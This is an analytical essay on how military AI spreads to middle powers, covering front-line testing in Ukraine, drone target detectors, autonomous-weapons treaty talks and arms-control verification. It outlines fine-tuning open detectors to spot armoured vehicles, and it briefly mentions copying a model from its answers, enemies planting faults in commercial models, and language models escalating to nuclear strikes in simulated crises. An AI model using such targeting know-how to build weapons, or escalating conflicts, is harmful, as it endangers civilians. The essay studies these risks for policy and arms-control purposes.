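Companies need to try their equipment at the front to learn whether a drone will survive jamming or whether a soldier can operate it in the cold, because recorded images cannot show this. On 1 July 2026 sUAS News' *Airbus and Brave1 partner to boost Ukrainian defence innovation* (2026) published a memorandum between Airbus Defence and Space and Brave1, the Ukrainian state agency that connects the armed forces with technology companies. It was Brave1's first strategic partnership with a large Western manufacturer.

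Airbus and Brave1 plan joint task forces covering work from early research to upgrades of equipment already in service. Airbus technology will enter Brave1's "Test in Ukraine" scheme, in which the partners try it at the front and send performance data to the developers. Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's chief operating officer, said Ukrainian research cycles take days rather than months or years. The partners named no product, so the memorandum counts as announced.

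A cabinet resolution from April 2026 describes one way such a test can work, though Airbus may follow a different procedure. The defence ministry buys a small batch of a new product from a Ukrainian or foreign company and gives it to chosen units. The units use it in combat and report whether it performed as the maker claimed and whether it solved their problem. They can attach video, log files and intercepted radio traffic as evidence. If the report is favourable, the ministry can add the product to its formal supply list.

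No university can offer test access to the Ukrainian front. Airbus wanted it despite having decades of experience and plenty of engineers, which is good evidence that such access is scarce even for the richest companies.

### Starting from an open model

A team without access to Ukraine can start from a published model. For example, a few engineers who want a drone to recognise armoured vehicles in a desert can download an object detector trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs. The detector can already distinguish a truck from a rock, so they do not have to train it to recognise edges, wheels and shadows. They collect perhaps 5,000 aerial pictures of armoured vehicles, draw a box around each vehicle, and fine-tune the detector by continuing its training on those pictures alone.

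Fine-tuning a detector takes little computing, far less than training one from scratch. Training on 5,000 pictures, 50 times each, takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ calculations, which one good graphics card sustaining 10¹³ a second would finish in about two hours. Free software handles the training, and the team can ask an AI coding assistant to write the supporting scripts. Labelling the pictures takes much longer than the training, though some newer open models can draw the first boxes from a typed description, leaving people to correct the mistakes.

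The finished detector also runs on cheap hardware. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the American V-Bat drone, whose autonomy software needs a small computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The paper puts the American export threshold for chips at 48 times that. The threshold also depends on the number of bits in each calculation, so the true gap is probably nearer sixfold.

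These developments could help countries that will never build the largest models. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) expects that "good enough" open models will let smaller countries compete by finding uses for AI if investors lose patience with the most expensive models. Bego calls the forecast speculative and does not assess how well such systems work in battle.

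### What "Mind the Gap" adds

Open detectors recognise objects. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, can also help to find and follow people. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warns about this use. It argues that American policy has concentrated on the risk that such models might help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has paid too little attention to intelligence, surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces already use AI.

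They argue that rules based on computing power miss military models, because a small model built for one task often does it better than a large general one. They say restrictions on releasing a model's weights also fail, because outsiders can query a model, train a copy on its answers and sometimes recover pieces of its training data. They add that developers train general models on personal information scraped from the internet or bought from brokers, which nobody can reliably remove afterwards. A company that sells such a model around the world may therefore be supplying part of a surveillance system, although export officers would not recognise it as one. Khlaaf and her co-authors mention a project that linked smart glasses, face recognition and a foundation model to work out strangers' names and jobs.

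This argument is strong for the surveillance of people but weaker for the systems that joint centres usually work on, since personal data will not help a drone distinguish a tank from a tractor. The only American rule on weights, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, would not have covered published models. But Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in calling restrictions on weights futile. One of the attacks they cite recovered only part of a model, and a copy trained on another model's answers is usually worse than the original.

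They also argue that commercial models are unsafe for military use because nobody can trace all the data and human work that went into them, so an enemy could plant faults that the army would not find. If some armies will accept unreliable tools, the same models could still spread military power, as feared, and the least careful armies would gain the most.

### Is it too late to control research?

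Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, dislike autonomous weapons but oppose restricting AI research in response. They fear that governments will censor research, limit visas and make researchers obtain security clearances, which they think would damage science without stopping the weapons.

They argue that a ground robot that drives itself, detects soldiers and fires at them needs only extensions of published work on driverless cars and computer vision. The code is free, companies all over the world employ people who can use it, and the chips are ordinary. They cite a count of at least 24 types of loitering munition in 16 countries. Restricting the field now would not take the knowledge away from those who already have it. They expect the quality of the military data available for training to be the main limit on autonomous weapons. They would therefore protect military datasets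 and finished weapon models and leave basic research unrestricted.

They seem to have been right about data, since Britain has excellent AI researchers of its own and was still willing to bargain for access to Ukraine's platform. Khlaaf and colleagues also want tighter control of military data, though they are worried about a different danger.

The argument that knowledge has spread too widely for individuals to matter is less convincing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then became the father of China's rocket programme, to show that driving researchers out can backfire. His case also shows how much knowledge one experienced person can take to another country. Published AI knowledge has spread, but experience of putting a model into a weapon may not have, and they acknowledge that this integration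 takes "non-trivial" work. Their evidence that enough engineers can do it is the large number of AI products on sale, but few of those products have to work under enemy attack.

Their conclusion therefore applies more to open research, which American law already leaves largely uncontrolled, than to training in joint centres.

### What a download leaves out

Integration is difficult partly because a detector is only one part of a larger system. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and takes a fifth of a second to change course after its camera takes a picture, it travels six metres in that time, so the software has to predict where both the drone and the target will be. The delay varies with the battery, the temperature and the other programs on the computer. Engineers usually discover such problems by flying, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge.

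The share of targets a detector finds does not show how often its detections are wrong. A detector that finds 70 per cent of enemy vehicles would find 14 in an area where 20 of 1,000 vehicles belong to the enemy. If it also wrongly marked 2 per cent of the other 980, it would add about 20 false alarms, so most of the vehicles it marked would be harmless. An operator can dismiss the mistakes, but a drone that attacked by itself would choose harmless vehicles more often than enemy ones. Ukraine's ministry has published the share of targets its detector finds but not its false alarm rate.

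Certification, the formal judgement that a system is safe enough to use, needs a lot of evidence. If a system passes *n* independent trials without an error, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Frames from one video do not count as independent trials, because they show nearly the same scene. Small teams seldom have that much varied data, or anyone who has designed such a trial.

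The test range and the recordings usually have to come from the company or the armed forces, though supporters of joint centres can argue that the centres provide them. Singapore got its counter-drone prototype without a university partner. Ukraine now offers companies both recordings and a front line to test on, which makes a campus less attractive as a source of data or a place to test. A joint centre can still supply trained people if the company's engineers actually work beside local ones.

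| Route | Speed | Cost to the recipient | Supplier's control | What is left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint centre | Years | Often millions, which the host government shares | Strong over the company's designs, weak over the people it trains | Trained people, and a laboratory if the money continues |
| Avengers AI Labs | Probably months | Free to Ukrainian companies; no published price for foreign partners | Strong: the images stay in Ukraine, and exporting a model needs approval | A trained model that grows out of date |
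| Testing at the front | Days per cycle, according to Brave1 | Unpublished | Ukraine chooses the products and the units | Performance data, and engineers who have seen what failed |
| Open models and code | Hours to train, weeks to prepare the data | Labelling and ordinary computers | None after publication | A basic detector, and skill if the team built it themselves |

The speeds in the table are partly judgements, because neither Britain nor Denmark has finished a model. They also leave out the years a country may have spent preparing. Training on Avengers AI Labs requires engineers who can design a model, assess its errors and connect it to a drone. Britain already had many such engineers in its companies and universities, and Denmark had set up a defence AI centre before it signed.

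A country whose engineers can repair a basic target detector can now get one faster by downloading it than through a foreign company's partnership with its universities. A country without such engineers can download the same detector in an afternoon but may not be able to repair it, and universities still have to train people who can. The foreign company is harder to replace when the country wants to put the detector into a weapon and has no arms industry of its own to learn from.

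## What the spread has meant for wars and arms control

More middle powers now own armed drones, and some are adding software that finds or follows targets. Optimists expect fewer wars, because a state that can hit back cheaply is less likely to be attacked and depends less on a great power for protection. Pessimists argue that governments take risks with drones that they would not take with pilots, and that machines reacting within seconds leave leaders little time to stop a clash from escalating. Recent wars offer some evidence on cost and dependence but almost none on speed, because people still chose nearly all the targets.

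### Four wars with supplied drones

The crew of a remotely piloted drone, such as Türkiye's TB2, watch its video from the ground, choose a target and fire. The aircraft may fly itself between two points, but this autonomy doesn't extend to the attack. The table's last column covers only public evidence that a weapon could find or choose a target without a person.

| War | Main supplied drones | Autonomy in attack |
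|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish TB2 and small Kargu-2 attack drones; Chinese drones from the UAE | UN experts wrote that the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link, but did not show that one had chosen its own target |
| Ethiopia, 2020–22 | Turkish TB2, Iranian Mohajer-6 and Chinese Wing Loong | None documented |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Israeli Harop for India; Turkish Songar for Pakistan, according to India | The Harop can home in on a radar by itself, but India has not published how it used the weapon |
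| Sudan, since 2023 | Turkish and Iranian drones for the army; Chinese-made drones for the rival Rapid Support Forces, reportedly from the UAE, which denies arming them | None documented |

Armed drones did not deter India or Pakistan from attacking in May 2025. Both countries had them, as well as nuclear weapons, when gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and India responded with air strikes on Pakistan. India's government said Pakistan then sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night, and Pakistan's armed forces said they had shot down dozens of India's Harop drones. The ceasefire came on 10 May, four days after the strikes began. Cheap drones let both governments keep attacking without sending pilots over the border, which may have prolonged the exchange but may also have kept it smaller. The leaders had hours or days for most of their decisions, so the crisis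 did not show what happens when machines set the pace of fighting.

Drones helped Ethiopia's government survive in late 2021, when Tigrayan forces were advancing towards Addis Ababa. Strikes on the Tigrayans' supply lines helped the army to push them back within weeks. This supports the optimists on military strength but not on deterrence, since the war was already a year old. Drones also killed civilians, including more than 50 in a January 2022 strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit.

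The war in Sudan supports the pessimists. Both sides obtained drones from abroad, and in May 2025 the Rapid Support Forces used them to attack Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, hundreds of kilometres from the front. Even with drones, both sides still relied on foreign patrons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) counts at least six outside states giving material support in the war.

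No public evidence links the weapons used in these wars to a foreign arms company's centre at a university. The Turkish Aerospace office in Islamabad had flown only its scale model by May 2025. Indian press reports identified a Turkish-designed loitering munition, the YIHA-III, as a joint product of Baykar and the Pakistani air force's technology park. If the reports were right, Baykar's research unit at the park did much more than its vague announcement described, but the air force runs the park and no university is known to have had a part in the weapon.

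Ordinary graduate study is the clearest path from a campus to these battlefields. Selçuk Bayraktar, who led the TB2's design, took master's degrees at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT in the 2000s and then returned to his family's company in Türkiye. His education does not fully explain the aircraft, but like the Brazilian graduates who built Embraer, he had an employer at home that could use what he knew.

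### Can small wars lead to large ones?

Most research on AI and war concentrates on the great powers. In August 2026, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang asked whether other conflicts could be at least a tenth as important a source of catastrophe. They examined whether smaller wars could plausibly increase three dangers: war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism, and people losing control of advanced AI. They found good reason to take the first two seriously and considered the third much more speculative. They did not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they could not measure how the two sources of catastrophe compare.

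Their category includes civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. It therefore covers Russia's war in Ukraine, the source of much of their evidence on military AI.

They describe direct escalation as a chain:

*risk = rate of smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)*

In the formula, involvement means that great powers back opposite sides, and the last term is the share of crises that nobody calms. The result is called a conditional probability, but it is closer to an expected number of great-power wars over a period, because the formula includes how often smaller wars occur.

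The formula comes without figures, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose great powers back opposite sides in 30 per cent of smaller wars, pressure to escalate follows in 20 per cent of those, and efforts to calm it fail 5 per cent of the time. The chance that any one war spreads is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.3 per cent. If forged videos and faster weapons raised the failure rate to 10 per cent, the risk would double even if the number of wars stayed the same.

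One objection is that the Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, none of which became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In 41 per cent of them, the adversary escalated anyway. They also cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American missile-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but these are weak support because they did not arise from proxy wars.

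A record of no escalations also offers limited reassurance. By the rule of thumb that drone testers use, 40 independent wars without an escalation would still be consistent with a risk of about 7 per cent for each war. But the wars were not independent, and governments learned from each crisis.

Kempkey and colleagues think the safeguards against escalation in past proxy wars may not survive AI. Leaders had direct lines to each other and usually had hours to decide, and a patron could distance itself from what its proxy did. An autonomous drone that hit a great power's ship by mistake would strain these safeguards. But AI could also improve early warning, and they conclude that the added risk from proxy wars is real but may be small.

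A second formula covers indirect effects, in which smaller wars worsen relations between great powers without drawing them in. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the share of crises that end in war, by an "instability effect". A value of 1 means smaller wars make no difference. Kempkey and colleagues judge the value to be above 1 but do not say by how much.

### Why diffusion is nearly certain

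Their most confident finding, which they call "close to certain", is that wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They cite the AI that both armies in Ukraine already use. Russia's Lancet munitions carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of the flight, and by 2024 Ukraine's Avengers software was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. They also describe an exchange between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory, and Iran learns from how its Shahed drones perform and passes improved systems to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

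Much of this evidence concerns drones more than AI, a distinction Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss terrorism. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, although the attacks had increased long before that report. Kempkey and colleagues write that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread so far. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge, because the recruits wanted practice in a war even though manuals and videos were already available.

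The spread of military AI to middle powers may make a great-power war more likely, but the increase in risk is uncertain and possibly modest. Weapons that favour the attacker tempt each side to strike first, faster weapons leave less time to correct mistakes, and established rivals have been much more likely to go to war when they were in an arms race. Each of these reasons may fail, however. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted such heavy losses on massed armoured attacks that they favour the defender, which should discourage invasions. Some of the military spending may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened without any war to learn from, and competition can end in stable deterrence.

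### Is it an arms race?

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre rejected the label "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In a strict arms race, rivals increase their military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to each other. According to Kempkey and colleagues, Scharre argued that military AI fails this test because spending on it was far below arms-race levels, and because AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted the way warships can. He thought the competition was closer to a security dilemma, in which each state arms for its own safety, frightens its neighbours into doing the same, and ends up no safer.

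The spending figures behind the argument are old, and armed forces have since put much more money into autonomous systems. But the point about counting still holds, especially for middle powers, where a joint centre may train engineers for a bank, a car maker and a missile company in the same room.

A security dilemma can lead to war even if it is not an arms race, and Morocco's drone factory can worry Algeria without the two countries being in a race. Scharre's distinction between arms races and security dilemmas is useful mainly because they call for different remedies. Two sides in a race can agree to limit their numbers of weapons, but two sides that fear each other's intentions may gain more from being open about what they are building and how they would use it.

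### The summits on responsible military AI

Middle powers created a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, to promote this kind of openness. The Netherlands held the first in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in early 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding statement for countries to endorse. The commitments are mostly uncontroversial, such as using AI in line with the laws of war.

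About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two international statements on military AI, but only 35 endorsed the third, and the United States and China were not among them, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They blame the drop more on the wider rift between the United States and its allies than on any dispute over AI, because governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose.

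Horowitz, whose theory of adoption capacity helps explain why some armies change faster than others, argues with Lauren Kahn that middle powers should keep holding the summits regardless. They say countries could use the summits to share good practice and help poorer ones build expertise, which would link the diplomats who want limits with the armed forces already buying the technology.

Their proposal has a side effect that they do not discuss. An army that learns to test a target detector properly also becomes better at using one, so this training could prevent accidents and still add to the spread, as a joint centre does. The summit hosts also have an interest in both building military AI and regulating it. South Korea founded a defence AI research centre in the same year it hosted the summit. A country that builds such weapons has good reason to want rules for them, so this is not necessarily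 hypocrisy, but these mixed interests make strict limits unlikely to come from the summits.

### The United Nations talks

Binding rules would have to come from elsewhere. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems met formally for 30 days to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine-made transcript).

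Despite the consensus, states still disagreed widely. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made important deletions and changes at the last minute. Türkiye, one of the largest drone exporters, had been ready to accept the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report weaker than the discussions behind it, but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

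The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off choosing between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the draft is finished. Decisions need consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating it.

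The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has, for the first time, the job of writing an instrument, but any member can still prevent it from becoming law.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the forum and write their own, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch had warned of this in March, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. A separate treaty could be stricter, but the countries that supply drones might not join. Türkiye, Israel, South Korea and Pakistan are all outside the cluster munitions treaty, and several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia.

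### What the draft would cover

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters in advance. The version adopted in September 2026 changed some of the draft.

A drone sent to attack any tank in a certain area would therefore fall under the description. The Harop probably would too when it searches for radars by itself. But a drone that only follows a truck its operator has already marked probably would not, because a person has identified and selected the target. Much of the autonomy on cheap drones in Ukraine is of this kind, so a treaty based on the draft might not cover the most common systems.

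The draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons it covers. It says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure the system cannot significantly change its own mission through machine learning without human intervention. They should also test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators.

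The draft's one rule on transfers would bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. This category is narrow because a careful army could use most drones lawfully somewhere, such as against warships far out at sea. The rule would therefore still allow the sale of those drones to a careless army.

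### Teaching and joint research

No clause in the draft mentions universities, joint research or the teaching of engineers, and the draft's references to training concern only operators and their commanders. Two clauses come close to covering such partnerships. One asks states to review a weapon's legality while they are still studying or developing it, which could apply to a prototype at a joint centre if the army had ordered it. The other requires states to prevent violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. But a company engineer who teaches students to track vehicles would not violate the draft, and the students' later work would be a matter for their own government.

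According to In den Bosch's summary, the final report describes the weapons and covers the laws of war, human control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. The summary mentions no rules on research. Their absence would be unsurprising, since the group's mandate was about weapons and many of the participating states want their own universities to do such research.

Other agreements leave a similar gap. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers weapons, ammunition and parts, but not know-how. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement between 35 states, counts instruction and training as technical assistance, but it concentrates on missiles and drones that can carry heavy loads a long way. A target detector that fits on a quadcopter is outside its main purpose. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime leaves each licensing decision to the supplier's government. No international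 instrument therefore regulates a Turkish, French or Israeli company's joint centre as such.

Extending the UN draft to cover research would be hard to justify because so much of the research also has civil uses. Universities could publish their agreements with foreign arms companies, in line with Heathershaw's call for openness. That would fit better with the summits, which aim to build confidence, than with a weapons treaty.

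### Should AI researchers lead arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that diplomats cannot handle arms control for military AI alone. They argue that arms control reduced the danger of nuclear war, but that neither its diplomacy nor its inspection methods are ready for AI. Because the missing methods are technical, they want AI researchers to take a leading part in developing them.

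A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so experts built equipment that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, and any trained inspector could check the result. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure what an AI system will do, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

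Drones make arms control harder to verify because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. The owner could replace that software the day after an inspection. Researchers might help by solving technical problems that few diplomats could, such as designing tamper-resistant logs of who approved each attack, or tests that show how a system behaves when it loses contact with its operator.

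Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. This is a reason to keep such models away from decisions about war, but it provides little evidence about the narrow recognition software that most joint centres work on.

They concede several obstacles to arms control. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons. Small laboratories can make advances, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. They accept that it may be too early for formal AI arms control and suggest starting with exchanges of information, as Horowitz and others had proposed.

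A more basic objection is that more knowledge may not produce a treaty. In September the governments agreed on a detailed text, but in November several of them still refused to negotiate a treaty. Better inspection methods might remove one excuse for refusing, but they would not answer Russia's stated objection that existing law is enough. The nuclear agreements that Fujimoto and Benz admire were also mostly bargains between two superpowers that could threaten each other. A deal on autonomous drones would need dozens of suppliers to agree, and suppliers in Ankara and Seoul, for example, have little to fear from each other.

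Researchers are not neutral either. Many work for companies that sell to armed forces, or on defence grants, and Widder, Gururaja and Suchman's study of American funding calls suggests that the money shapes the questions they ask. An arms control expert might reasonably prefer researchers to advise and governments to stay in charge. The 2018 boycott of KAIST showed both the influence and the limits of researchers, who won a promise within days but arranged no way of checking it.
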